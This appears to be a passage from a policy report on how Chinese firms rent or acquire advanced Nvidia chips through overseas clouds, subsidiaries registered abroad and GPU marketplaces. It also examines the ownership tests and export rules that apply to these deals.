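A year earlier, Derek Aw had arranged a deal of about the same size with no telecoms company behind him. Aw, a former bitcoin miner, persuaded investors in the United States and Dubai to help pay for servers with Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Quartz's *Nvidia chips are banned in China*, which summarises another Wall Street Journal investigation. In June 2024 his company put more than 300 of the servers into a data centre in Brisbane, or at least 2,400 H100s at the usual eight chips per server. Three weeks later they were processing AI work for a company in Beijing.

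Aw's company was closer to a very small neocloud with one large customer than to a broker, although press reports call him one. It raised money from investors, placed the servers in an Australian data centre and supplied the computing. Paid work began three weeks after installation, which strongly suggests that the customer was ready before the servers were, though the published accounts don't give the date of the contract.

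Law in Action's *US-China Locked in Perpetual Cat and Mouse Game* says Chinese buyers could still get Nvidia chips from grey-market sellers, but the process was cumbersome and could not meet the needs of big users. Aw said that because there is demand and profit, "naturally someone will provide the supply."

The Beijing company's name has not been made public. Aw's company presumably knew it, because it was running the customer's work, and Aw was willing to describe the arrangement to a newspaper. The customer was therefore distant from Nvidia, which declined to comment, and anonymous to the public, but there is no evidence that it deceived its provider. Quartz reports that some Chinese engineers used cryptocurrency to help them rent chips anonymously, which would hide them from the provider too, but it does not say that Aw's customer did so.

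Lawyers told the Wall Street Journal that the buyers, sellers and brokers in this trade were not breaking any law. That view fits the rules of the time for Aw's Brisbane cluster, provided the servers reached Australia lawfully and his company had no Chinese headquarters or parent. For his next project, he was looking for investors in Saudi Arabia and South Korea to build a cluster of Blackwell chips for a Singapore company with a Chinese parent, according to Asia Business Daily's *China's AI Chip Import Blockade Solution*. By the reasoning of the 2009 letter, he could rent computing power to that company but would need a licence to sell it the servers.

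### Datasection's undisclosed customer

Datasection's deals are larger and involve an extra intermediary. Lee and Chen report in *Inventec wins Datasection server deal to supply first B300 AI supercluster* that, besides the 5,000 chips for Osaka, the company agreed to buy 1,250 servers with 10,000 B300 chips from the manufacturer Inventec for a cluster in Sydney. According to MEXC, these chips cost $521 million, and a second three-year contract, worth $800 million, backed the Sydney project. DigiCo, an Australian property trust, owns the Sydney building, so the chips' owner and their host are separate companies.

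Datasection told its investors that the customer was one of the world's largest cloud-service providers. The Financial Times and Barron's have identified it as Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat. The Financial Times relied on people familiar with the deals. Its report, quoted in Wccftech's *China Tencent gains access to Nvidia Blackwell AI chips*, says Tencent has a relationship with Datasection "via a third party" and puts the contracts at more than $1.2 billion, which agrees with the sum of the Osaka and Sydney figures. Barron's relied on a person who had learned of the connection through business dealings, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. Asked whether Tencent was the customer, Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, said, "I don't say yes; I don't say no."

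The details of the chips, prices and contracts are reasonably reliable because the company announced them. Tencent is probably the user. Unnamed sources identified it, but they spoke to two newspapers, and the company has had an easy opportunity to deny it.

Datasection rents to an intermediary, which supplies the end customer, and few published cases come closer to a sublease. w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* calls the company's dependence on one intermediary and one undisclosed end customer its most significant structural risk. Datasection expects 79.9 billion yen from that relationship in the financial year to March 2027. It describes the end customer as one of the largest cloud providers in the world, so it must have a fair idea who that is. The arrangement keeps the name from shareholders and the public, but does not show that Datasection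 didn't know it. An intermediary can also have ordinary uses, such as taking on credit risk or handling payment.

The deals were apparently lawful when Datasection made them. Nvidia told Barron's that the rules are meant to let approved companies set up and run clouds in places the controls do not cover. *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, says despite its title that the access did not violate the rules of the time. The entry is an automatically generated digest of press reports, so it is weaker evidence than a lawyer's opinion. Nvidia's statement about approved companies applies to Datasection, which built and operated the cloud, and not to its tenant. As in Jakarta, the operator was left to decide whether to accept the tenant.

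### ByteDance and Aolani Cloud

ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, planned to use a cluster more than fifteen times the size of INF's. In March 2026 Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to deploy about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia, or about 36,000 chips at 72 per system. The hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion. ByteDance intended to use the cluster for research and development outside China and to serve its customers around the world.

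Aolani would formally own and operate the cluster, and Aivres would again supply the servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. A spokesperson said Aolani was then operating about $100 million worth of hardware. The new cluster would be worth 25 times as much, and it was not completely clear who was paying for it.

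If a bank lends to Aolani on the strength of ByteDance's lease, it is financing an ordinary, though very large, rental. If ByteDance itself advanced the money for the servers, a regulator might ask whether Aolani was buying them for its own business or on ByteDance's behalf. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* makes a similar distinction about Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose data centres appear to serve Chinese customers remotely. This is not necessarily illegal, but it can be if done on behalf of a Chinese company. No published account shows that ByteDance paid for Aolani's servers, and a large prepayment alone would not prove that Aolani bought them for ByteDance, since tenants prepay for many things they never own.

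Aolani knew it was dealing with ByteDance in this plan. Nvidia said publicly that ByteDance could lawfully use such a cluster if it was built in compliance with the export controls, and Aolani told Reuters that it followed all applicable export rules. Nobody has shown otherwise. Some headlines described the cluster as a finished deployment, but the March reports describe a plan and are not evidence that ByteDance ever had 36,000 chips running in Malaysia.

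### The accusation about Moonshot in Thailand

On 22 July 2026, days after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, Michael Kratsios of the White House wrote on X that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably to train its models (quoted in Quartz, 2026). The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell line. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of copying the abilities of Anthropic's Fable model by training on its outputs, a practice known as distillation.

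The two claims about chips have different legal consequences. If Moonshot acquired GB300 servers, in Thailand or anywhere else, the seller needed a licence because Moonshot has its headquarters in Beijing. If it only used another company's servers over the internet, that was not illegal at the time, according to Stanciuc. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) describes the accusation as breaking US export controls, without distinguishing between the two claims. Kratsios's sentence leaves unclear whether the servers Moonshot acquired were the ones it used in Thailand.

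Moonshot did not immediately respond. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded" in a statement carried by The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, but then discussed intellectual property. China's commerce ministry later rejected the accusation of distillation in a reply translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Neither reply covered the Thai servers in any detail.

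The American side has published little more. Kratsios's sentence doesn't include the name of a Thai company, the number of chips or a date. He had not coordinated the post with the Commerce Department, according to Stanciuc. A few days later, the enforcement arm of BIS began a review with separate lists of countries where black markets move chips into China and countries where Chinese firms use chips remotely.

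It is therefore impossible to say whether the Thai provider knew that Moonshot was the customer, or whether Nvidia did. If the claim about acquired servers is true, there may have been a breach of export law, but remote use alone would not establish one. Moonshot was looking for computing abroad. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that in November 2026 the company dropped a deal for Blackwell chips at a data centre in Indonesia, in the same week that the new US rule appeared. At the Osaka price, $150 million would rent about 5,500 chips for a year. The deal makes a rental in Thailand more plausible, but it doesn't show whether Moonshot bought servers there.

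### Sellers and lenders start asking about tenants

In all these arrangements, chip sellers could check the buyer and leave someone else to check the tenant. Nvidia began to move away from that at the start of November 2026 with its 51% non-Chinese quota. According to Radar Digital's *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (2026), Nvidia gave the guidance verbally and only for new contracts, and it was unclear how binding the guidance was.

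This kind of quota is hardest to meet for a neocloud that has built its only cluster for one Chinese tenant. If Nvidia counts a provider's whole business rather than each site, a telecoms company with a large cloud business could easily meet the quota while leasing an entire cluster to a company like INF. Subleases are even harder to count. If a Japanese firm holds the lease and a Chinese company uses the chips, the provider's sales look entirely non-Chinese unless Nvidia asks who the tenant is leasing them for.

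Within weeks the terms had tightened further, to outright refusals to supply neoclouds that had Chinese tenants, as Stan described on 26 November. Nvidia also told partners, including Dell and Supermicro, that it would temporarily suspend server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, an industry insider said in Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026).

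Yicai Global reports that a company with a data centre in Malaysia and many Chinese clients recently tried to extend its loans, but the lenders delayed, citing due diligence. A signed contract with a Chinese tenant used to make such a cluster worth financing, but it can now put both the chip supply and the loan at risk. A provider that still wants the business therefore has a reason to prefer a tenant whose papers show another country.

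## Companies registered outside China with Chinese owners

A Chinese group can register a subsidiary in Singapore within days and give a cloud provider a genuine certificate of incorporation. The certificate shows where the subsidiary is registered, but not who owns it or who directs its staff.

### Where a company belongs

Suppose the speech company in Shenzhen sets up a Singapore subsidiary to rent its 512 GPUs in Johor. The whole group might look like this:

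- Two founders, who live in Shenzhen, own
  - a holding company in the Cayman Islands (no staff), which owns
    - the speech company in Shenzhen (300 staff and all the managers), which owns
      - a subsidiary in Singapore (one local director), which signs for the GPUs.

The subsidiary's place of registration is Singapore, because it was formed under Singapore law. Its headquarters is in Shenzhen, where senior people run the business, even if its letterhead gives another address. The ultimate parent is the Cayman holding company, which has no operations in the Caribbean, so its headquarters is also in Shenzhen. The two founders are the beneficial owners, since they ultimately receive the profits and can sell the group. Day-to-day control belongs to whoever approves the spending and decides what runs on the machines, often a manager who owns no shares.

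Courts and governments have used different tests of a company's nationality. English law starts with where a company is registered. Several continental European countries traditionally looked to the "real seat", where the company is managed. Wartime courts also considered its owners and directors. In Daimler v Continental Tyre (1916), the House of Lords held that a company registered in England could count as an enemy because German residents held all but one of its shares and made up its whole board.

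The Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese under the 2023 US chip rule, whose headquarters test also covers a buyer's ultimate parent. The location of a company's headquarters can also be disputed. In Hertz v. Friend (2010), the US Supreme Court looked for the "nerve center" from which a company's officers direct it, and warned that a mail drop or a bare office would not qualify. That case was about which courts could hear a lawsuit and doesn't bind export officials, but a one-room office in Singapore raises the same doubt about whether it is the real headquarters.

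Some common corporate changes affect only a few of these answers:

| Change | Registration | Headquarters | Ultimate parent | Beneficial owner | Day-to-day control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group opens a Singapore subsidiary | Singapore | Shenzhen, unless the managers move | Same | Same | Usually Shenzhen |
| Affiliate takes a new name | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Group sells off a company | Same | May move | The buyer's group | The buyer, unless it holds the shares for the old owner | The buyer, unless the old managers still give the orders |
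| Nominee becomes a director | Same | Same | Same | Same | The nominee on paper, someone else in fact |

A nominee director holds the post but follows somebody else's instructions. Providing nominee directors is a routine service in Singapore, because every company there needs at least one director who lives in the country and a foreign group may have nobody to send. A local accountant on the board is therefore weak evidence either that a company is hiding its owners or that it is independent of them.

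A sale is the hardest change to judge from outside, because the documents look much the same whether or not the old owner has given up control. Someone can also control a company through contracts, without owning shares in it, and a search of share registers won't find those contracts. Many Chinese internet companies with foreign shareholders control their businesses in China this way, because Chinese law limits foreign ownership of those businesses.

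### RiCloud AI and its parent in Shenzhen

On 25 November 2026, CBS News reported on Chinese-owned Nvidia customers registered in the United States in *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026). C4ADS, a research group that had traced chip routes in *Covert Compute*, analysed the companies' ownership at CBS's request, according to Deutscher's *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (2026).

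One of the two companies is RiCloud AI Inc., a data centre business in San Jose. Its parent, Yuxing InfoTech Investment Holdings, is headquartered in Shenzhen and listed in Hong Kong, according to ChinaTechNews.com's summary of the findings, *based firms with Chinese owners buying advanced Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026). Nvidia made RiCloud a partner by December 2025, about ten weeks after RiCloud was incorporated, and later a "preferred" partner. That status brings priority access to advanced chips, along with software and technical support.

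Faisal (2026), in *CBS Investigation*, reports that Nvidia's public filings record RiCloud's purchases as domestic US sales. This is correct by place of registration, and it matters legally because a delivery between two California addresses is not an export. But assuming Yuxing is the group's ultimate parent, RiCloud counts as Chinese under the 2023 rule, so a seller would need a licence to deliver the same chips to a RiCloud site in Singapore.

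Yuxing's chief executive and co-owner, Cong Yu, heads a related RiCloud company in California, so parent and subsidiary seem to be linked by more than a shareholding. CBS also found that Yu has a degree in national defence mobilisation from a college run by the Chinese military. The degree gives a seller reason to ask more questions, but it is not evidence of who uses RiCloud's machines.

In the best-documented onward deal, RiCloud agreed in 2026 to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a whisky importer in Taiwan, for $120 million. Agencia's net income in 2025 was $609,000. At the price Datasection agreed for its Sydney cluster, 300 such servers would cost about $125 million, so the lease is worth roughly as much as the hardware. According to ChinaTechNews.com, Agencia took on between $488 million and $598 million of AI data centre commitments after appointing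 a new chairman, Li Qiang. Li also chairs Yuxing, RiCloud's parent company.

Agencia, a whisky importer, has no obvious reason to train an AI model, so it presumably plans to resell the computing power. Reporters have not identified its customers, who may not be Chinese. Agencia did not respond to CBS. In February it had described its move into data centres as part of "a broader review of strategic opportunities outside its core whisky business."

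Nvidia did not answer CBS's questions about the background checks it ran before making RiCloud a partner. The US government has not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of wrongdoing. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026), it has not accused Aivres, the second company, either. Faisal points out that the CBS report doesn't accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing.

CBS also looked at Topmost, a company suspected of smuggling. Deutscher writes that Topmost reportedly has links to a California businessman whom prosecutors recently charged with smuggling GPUs to China. Topmost describes itself on its website as an authorised reseller for the server maker 2CRSi. In October 2026, 2CRSi disclosed a grand jury subpoena about a client that it said "we ourselves had reported to the authorities."

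### Aivres, formerly Inspur

Aivres, the server maker that supplied the racks INF Tech rents in Jakarta, used to be called Inspur, like its Chinese parent. It changed its name after the United States put Inspur companies in China on the Entity List in March 2023. IANS's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026), which relays a New York Times investigation, reports that the business kept its offices and workforce. Aivres itself is not on the Entity List, and Nvidia ranks it as an "elite" partner, its highest tier.

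Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, according to the newspaper's analysis of trade records. Servers with Blackwell chips made up about $3 billion of that.

Second-hand accounts of this analysis disagree about where the servers ended up. IANS reports that they were diverted from Southeast Asia to China, which would be smuggling. ChinaTechNews.com reports that Aivres supplied them to Megaspeed and Aolani, which provide cloud services to Alibaba and ByteDance. That would be rental, which was lawful at the time if neither buyer counted as a Chinese company under the 2023 rule. The second account is more specific because it identifies the buyers and the users. Import records can show that a server reached Malaysia, but not who logged in to it or whether someone later took it out of the country undeclared.

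### Megaspeed's origin and owners

Megaspeed International is a Singapore cloud company with affiliates in Malaysia and Thailand. It began as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese video game company. CNN, as quoted in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026), reported that Megaspeed went from an inactive gaming subsidiary to one of Asia's biggest buyers of cutting-edge American chips within three years.

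Much of the legal case depends on whether the Chinese owners really gave up Megaspeed. If they did, Megaspeed could buy advanced chips for Malaysia like any other Singapore company and rent them to Alibaba. If a company headquartered in China still controlled the group, every delivery of advanced chips since November 2023 needed a licence. The US government has been investigating Megaspeed's ownership for more than a year, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), and has not published a conclusion.

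Reporters have found several connections to China, none of them conclusive. The Financial Times published an investigation on 21 November 2026, based on company filings and interviews with more than a dozen people. *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the investigation, describes a link between Megaspeed and the Chinese games company Century Huatong. Kang Wei, reportedly the husband of Megaspeed's former chief executive Alice Huang, was an early investor in Century Huatong. This family connection does not show that Century Huatong is Megaspeed's parent company.

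*The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) uses corporate records to connect Megaspeed, through a complex network of companies, to historical Chinese state investment. Because the investment is historical, it does not establish that the Chinese state still owns a stake. US officials give "7Road International" as an alias for both the Singapore and the Thai company, which confirms where Megaspeed came from but not who owns it now.

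### How Megaspeed passed Nvidia's checks

According to 정, Nvidia asks bulk chip buyers for at least three years of corporate records and proof that most of their owners and executives are not Chinese nationals. Chinese companies used businesses registered abroad to get through this vetting, and 정 describes Megaspeed as one of these businesses.

Three years of records show that a company has existed that long, but not necessarily that it did any business, so an old gaming subsidiary may pass this check more easily than a genuine start-up. RiCloud was only about ten weeks old when it became a partner. Nvidia may have accepted records from RiCloud's parent, or it may not apply the requirement to American buyers.

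The nationality check also doesn't match the 2023 rule, which depends on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters. A company with mostly Singaporean executives can belong to a group in Shanghai, while a Chinese citizen who has lived in Singapore for twenty years can own a company with no parent. It is also unclear how Nvidia counts owners. Three foreign shareholders with 10% each would outnumber a Chinese shareholder who controls the company with 70%.

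Alice Huang had a personal relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, which raised the question of whether Nvidia vetted Megaspeed as strictly as other buyers. The Treasury has asked Nvidia to account for its chip sales, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants to find out who was responsible for complying with the export rules.

The Department of Justice (2026) published the official chronology on 17 November in a joint statement with the Commerce Department. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed the same month and interviewed Alice Huang. The sequence suggests that Nvidia acted because of the government's request rather than its own vetting,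 though the statement doesn't give a reason.

A "no sell" list is also less effective when the chips come through another company. According to the Financial Times, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate Speedmatrix imported goods with a declared value of $4.6 billion from Aivres in the year from December 2024. The last five months of that year came after Nvidia put Megaspeed on the list. Nvidia says it cut off Megaspeed and its affiliates in 2025. The annual total doesn't show whether Aivres stopped delivering in June.

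### The smuggling allegations against Megaspeed

The smuggling allegation is separate from Megaspeed's rental business, although the same company could have done both. US officials allege that the network around Alice Huang diverted about 240,000 restricted chips, worth roughly $7.5 billion, into China, according to *FT Ties Alice Huang to $7.5 Billion Nvidia Chip Smuggling Network* (Faisal, 2026). This is more than the $4.6 billion that Speedmatrix imported from Aivres. Either the allegation covers other buyers or a longer period, or the officials valued the chips differently.

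The published evidence suggests, but does not prove, that some chips were sent on to China. 정 reports that in late 2024 BIS found powerful chips still in boxes at a Megaspeed site in Malaysia, which officials took as a sign that the chips might be going to China. Boxes alone prove little because a large cluster takes time to assemble, though a cloud company has good reason to install its chips quickly. Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that many of the chips Speedmatrix imported went to China. The newspaper also connected the route to a senior figure in Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate under US sanctions. Prince Group denies involvement.

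Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. It told the Associated Press that Alice Huang left the company on 30 August 2025 and that it has hired outside lawyers for an internal inquiry (黃, 2026, *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*). The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Its statement refers to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" and announces no charges.

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, but did not say that any diversion had occurred. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), BIS will review applications for licences to supply them with a presumption of denial.

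One of the six, Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore, is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba, though BIS did not name a parent company. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use every legal means to protect its rights and reputation.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing could block sales to Megaspeed at all, because BIS had left out a footnote it often uses to extend such listings to chips made outside the United States. BIS officials rejected this reading because other rules already give them authority over advanced chips wherever they are made.

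### The 50% rule for affiliates

An Entity List entry traditionally covers only the company BIS names. A subsidiary is a separate legal entity, so BIS has to list it too, as it did with Speedmatrix and Megaspeed's Thai company.

In late September 2025, BIS removed this limit by issuing a rule known as the Affiliates Rule. Under it, a listed company's licence requirements also apply to any company that is at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies. If one listed company holds 30% of a firm and another holds 25%, the rule covers the firm because their combined stake is 55%. If listed companies hold less than 50% in total, their stake is only a warning sign that the exporter has to look into.

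The rule's 50% threshold applies separately to each link in a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns 50% of a holding company that owns 50% of a Singapore firm, the rule covers the Singapore firm, even though the listed company's economic share of it is only 25%. If the listed company owns 49% of the holding company, the rule does not cover the Singapore firm, even if the holding company owns all of it.

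Whether the rule covers Aivres depends on who owns how much of it. Tom's Hardware described Inspur as owning a third of Aivres's parent, which is below the 50% threshold, while CBS treats Aivres simply as a subsidiary. Several Inspur companies are on the Entity List. If one of them directly owns at least half of Aivres, the rule would cover Aivres, however small a stake the company above that parent holds in it. The rule might still have little practical effect, because the Entity List restricts exports, and a sale by Nvidia to Aivres within California is not an export. The rule would not affect RiCloud unless Yuxing or another of its owners was on the list.

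BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, and later evidence doesn't settle whether BIS extended it. On 23 November, 정 wrote that listing a company does not always bring in its affiliates automatically, and BIS named Megaspeed's affiliates individually that same day. Both facts are consistent with a continued suspension, but 정 was explaining how Inspur's American arm had stayed off the list, and BIS can name affiliates individually whether or not the rule is suspended. The November 2026 rule on remote access has its own ownership test, which doesn't depend on the suspension.

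### Why ownership is hard to check

To apply an ownership test, a provider first has to identify the owners. A company register usually shows the direct shareholders, which may be companies in other countries. In the speech company's case, a search that begins in Singapore leads to Shenzhen and then to the Cayman Islands, where the public can't look up a company's shareholders. Even a complete list may include nominees who hold shares for somebody else, and shareholders can transfer their shares the day after the check.

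Some governments collect the names of the people who control companies but don't publish them. Singapore requires companies to report these names, but only the authorities can consult the register. A cloud provider in Johor therefore has to ask a Singapore-registered customer who controls it and judge whether the answer is true.

Kenyon (2026) writes in *For Compliance Teams* that most analysts simply search for a company's name on official lists, and that some assume they are safe once they have confirmed that the company is in the United States. RiCloud and Aivres pass both checks, although their owners weren't especially hard to find. Yuxing is a public company, and Aivres used to have its parent's name. Megaspeed's owners are much harder to find. The Financial Times traced the network around it through hundreds of shell companies.

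In 2024, the United States began to build its own ownership register under the Corporate Transparency Act, which required many companies to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) who owned at least 25% of them or had substantial control. FinCEN exempted American companies in March 2025. A final rule made the exemption permanent on 14 August 2026, according to Orrick's *FinCEN Permanently Lifts Certain Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), and FinCEN will delete the information US persons had already filed. Federal investigators could have searched the register for RiCloud's owners, but Nvidia could not have, because the register was never open to the public.

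Only companies formed abroad that register to do business in the United States must now report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. A Singapore company that registers in California must name its Chinese beneficial owners unless an exemption applies. If the same owners form a new company in California, it doesn't have to report them.

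## Online marketplaces and token-based networks for renting GPUs

Some GPU marketplaces require only an email address and prepaid credit to rent a machine, and some token networks require only a cryptocurrency wallet, whereas a Chinese group that wants to rent through a Singapore subsidiary has to register one first. The machines range from single gaming cards to servers in certified data centres, and only some are of much use for training a large model.

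### From listing to payout

Vast.ai, an American marketplace with more than 10,000 listings, is a typical example. To list a machine, its owner installs Linux, Nvidia's drivers and Vast.ai's hosting software, opens some network ports and accepts a hosting agreement. The owner then sets a price per GPU-hour, a date when the offer ends, and the smallest number of GPUs a renter can take. A server with eight GPUs can have eight renters at once.

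Vast.ai's software tests each machine's memory, drivers, network and uptime before marking it "verified". These tests help renters avoid bad machines, but they don't check who owns or rents them.

To rent a GPU on Vast.ai, a renter signs up, confirms an email address and buys at least $5 of credit. According to the company's guide *Billing*, it takes cards through the payment firm Stripe and cryptocurrency through BitPay and Crypto.com. The renter then filters the listings by chip, price and network speed and picks a machine. The renter's program runs in a container, which bundles it with everything it needs and isolates it from the rest of the machine. Vast.ai updates the renter's balance every few seconds, and the work stops when the credit runs out.

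The renter connects directly to the machine, so the owner can see the connection's IP address. But the owner doesn't need the renter's name, and Vast.ai has no established way for owners to message renters.

Platforms often learn more about GPU owners than about renters, because they have to pay the owners. TensorDock's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the company pays owners by bank transfer at the end of each month, and that Stripe checks the identity of American owners to make sure the payment is legal. QuickPod's *Payouts & Taxes* says that owners in the United States who earn $600 or more in a year get a tax form, while owners abroad get no tax documents. Vast.ai doesn't provide them abroad either, according to its *Guide to Taxes*. Platforms have little commercial reason to identify renters who pay in advance, because those renters owe them nothing.

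### Platforms with accounts

A platform with ordinary accounts starts its record of a renter with an email address and a payment. A card payment is traceable to a bank, which has had to identify its customer, but a cryptocurrency payment may be traceable only to a wallet.

Some platforms also ask renters for a declaration about sanctions and export controls. ConductAtlas' *Export Controls and Sanctions Compliance* reproduces one such clause from the 2026 terms of RunPod, another GPU rental platform. Renters must declare that they are not on a US sanctions or export-control list, and that nobody in an embargoed country owns or controls them. The clause names Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and three regions of Ukraine as embargoed, but not China. A Shenzhen start-up that is on no such list could therefore make the declaration truthfully and rent openly in its own name.

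io.net has its own token, but about 95% of its users pay in dollars or in a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, so in practice it mostly works like a platform with accounts. It accepts cards from every country except North Korea, Iran, Syria, Cuba and Russia. Its staff review first deposits of $1,000 or more, and companies that want to pay by invoice must be legal entities and pass a credit check. A 2024 copy of its *Privacy Policy* lists name, postal address, phone number and job title among the details it may collect, though collecting a name is different from verifying it.

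Thunder Compute, a GPU cloud, refuses customers in certain countries. In June 2026 the list included China, Malaysia and Indonesia, but also Kenya, Mexico and Uruguay. The last three suggest the company was worried about payment fraud or something similar as well as export controls.

### Markets for data-centre machines

Other platforms sell time on machines in professional data centres. San Francisco Compute's *Terms of Service* (2025) describe a market that works rather like a commodity exchange. Each contract specifies a price, start time, number of servers, duration, region and machine type. A buyer's order that can't be filled at once stays open until somebody fills it or the buyer cancels it.

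San Francisco Compute knows more about its renters than Vast.ai has to know about its own. Customers apply for an account and go through onboarding, and each authorised user at a customer company must also apply. Customers may not share their logins, and they declare that they are not on the Entity List, controlled by a listed party or acting for one. They need San Francisco Compute's permission to resell unused time on the market. Even so, San Francisco Compute "makes no warranty as to the identity" of its customers, so a data centre that sells through this market can't treat the onboarding as a guarantee.

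Much of the vetting in this part of the trade covers the owners of the machines. To get data-centre status on Vast.ai, for instance, an owner needs a minimum number of servers and a site with an outside security certificate such as ISO 27001. Such a certificate protects renters' data but doesn't help anyone identify the renters. Nanos, Nishball and Patel, in *Vast.ai*, gave the marketplace a bronze rating, the lowest they still recommend, and complained that renters generally learn only where a machine is, not who runs it.

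Nvidia runs a service that, under its *Compute MatchMake System Terms and Conditions*, only connects organisations that need GPUs with providers that have them. It is therefore closer to a broker than a marketplace, and the provider presumably learns which organisation it is dealing with.

### Token networks

On Akash, a token network, a wallet takes the place of the account. The wallet has an address, a string of letters and numbers that doesn't reveal its owner's name or country. Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle* describes a rental in roughly these steps:

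1. The renter puts a deposit in escrow and posts a request on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The request states the hardware needed and the highest acceptable price.
2. Owners' software bids for the job, usually within two minutes.
3. The renter accepts a bid, and the ledger records a lease between the two addresses.
4. The renter sends the detailed instructions directly to the owner, and the containers start within about a minute.
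5. The network pays the owner from the deposit about every six seconds. At one cent each time, the rental costs $6 an hour.
6. When the lease ends, the renter gets back whatever is left of the deposit.

A program that enforces an agreement this way, without a company in the middle, is called a smart contract. Anyone can see on the ledger which address leased a machine from which other address, at what price and for how long. The machine's owner also receives the job's settings and the names of the software packages, which may reveal more about the renter than the ledger does.

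A renter can get the credit needed for the deposit by exchanging the network's token or paying by card. A card payment leaves a name with a payment company, so not everyone on a token network is anonymous.

The network may hold little information about the owners either. Akash Network's *Providers & Leases* explains that owners register on the ledger and publish their own location and hardware. Audits are optional, and Akash Network lets anyone vouch for what an owner has published. A regulator checking the ledger to see which country a chip is in would find the owner's claim, which may be wrong.

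A token network can also ask for names. The terms of Dispersed (2026), part of the Render network, require every user to give a full legal name, email address, nationality and home address. Its operator, a foundation in the Cayman Islands, may also ask for identity papers or company registration documents. Users must promise to obey export controls, including any on AI computing power. The terms are less consistent about checks on the owners of the machines. The foundation says in one passage that it will make reasonable efforts to check all of them before letting them in, but in another that it doesn't claim to have vetted any.

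### The 2024 report on Chinese engineers

The best-known account of Chinese users on such networks is Raffaele Huang's Wall Street Journal article of 26 August 2024, which also described Derek Aw's servers in Brisbane. According to the excerpts that Law in Action published, Chinese AI developers worked with brokers to use computing power overseas, and some hid their identity with techniques from cryptocurrency. They did so partly because the large American clouds' know-your-customer policies could make it hard for some Chinese customers to get the most advanced chips.

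On the platforms that Aw and others used, a smart contract set the terms, strings of letters and numbers identified the parties, and the buyer paid in cryptocurrency. Aw said that even he might not know the buyer's real identity. He and others said that Chinese AI companies often made these deals through subsidiaries in Singapore or elsewhere. An investigator who traced a wallet to a Singapore company might therefore still have to work out who controlled it.

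Aw's remark makes it less certain that his company knew its Beijing customer's name, although somebody knew that the customer was in Beijing. The article calls the sale of scattered computing power a "decentralized GPU model", but Aw's machines were all in one data centre, where a fast network could link them. If his customer paid through a decentralized platform, the smart contract hid the buyer's name, but an ordinary cluster did the computing.

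The excerpts give figures only for Aw's servers. They don't give the number of Chinese engineers who used these platforms, the platforms' names or the amount of computing involved. NDTV and Quartz summarised the same article, so they add no independent evidence. Both relayed the lawyers' view that the trade was legal, but that view applies to the rules before November 2026.

No comparable report seems to have appeared since 2024. The November 2026 coverage, including the articles by Downing and Stan, is about overseas clouds and neoclouds. This is only weak evidence that Chinese users have left the marketplaces, because reporters would struggle to find a few hundred small rentals under false or missing names. A trade in large clusters is harder to hide because the owners have to raise money and lease space.

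Demand may also have been limited. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* relays a 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia's high-end chips were cheaper to use in China than in the United States. At those prices, a small Chinese laboratory would have had little reason to look abroad. The market may be different for newer chips. In the disputed financing papers that name Moonshot, the rent for B300 servers in China was about four and a half times the American rate. Downing describes both overseas rentals and cards that comply with the rules as running short in November 2026, which could push more small users towards marketplaces.

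### Why distance is a problem for training

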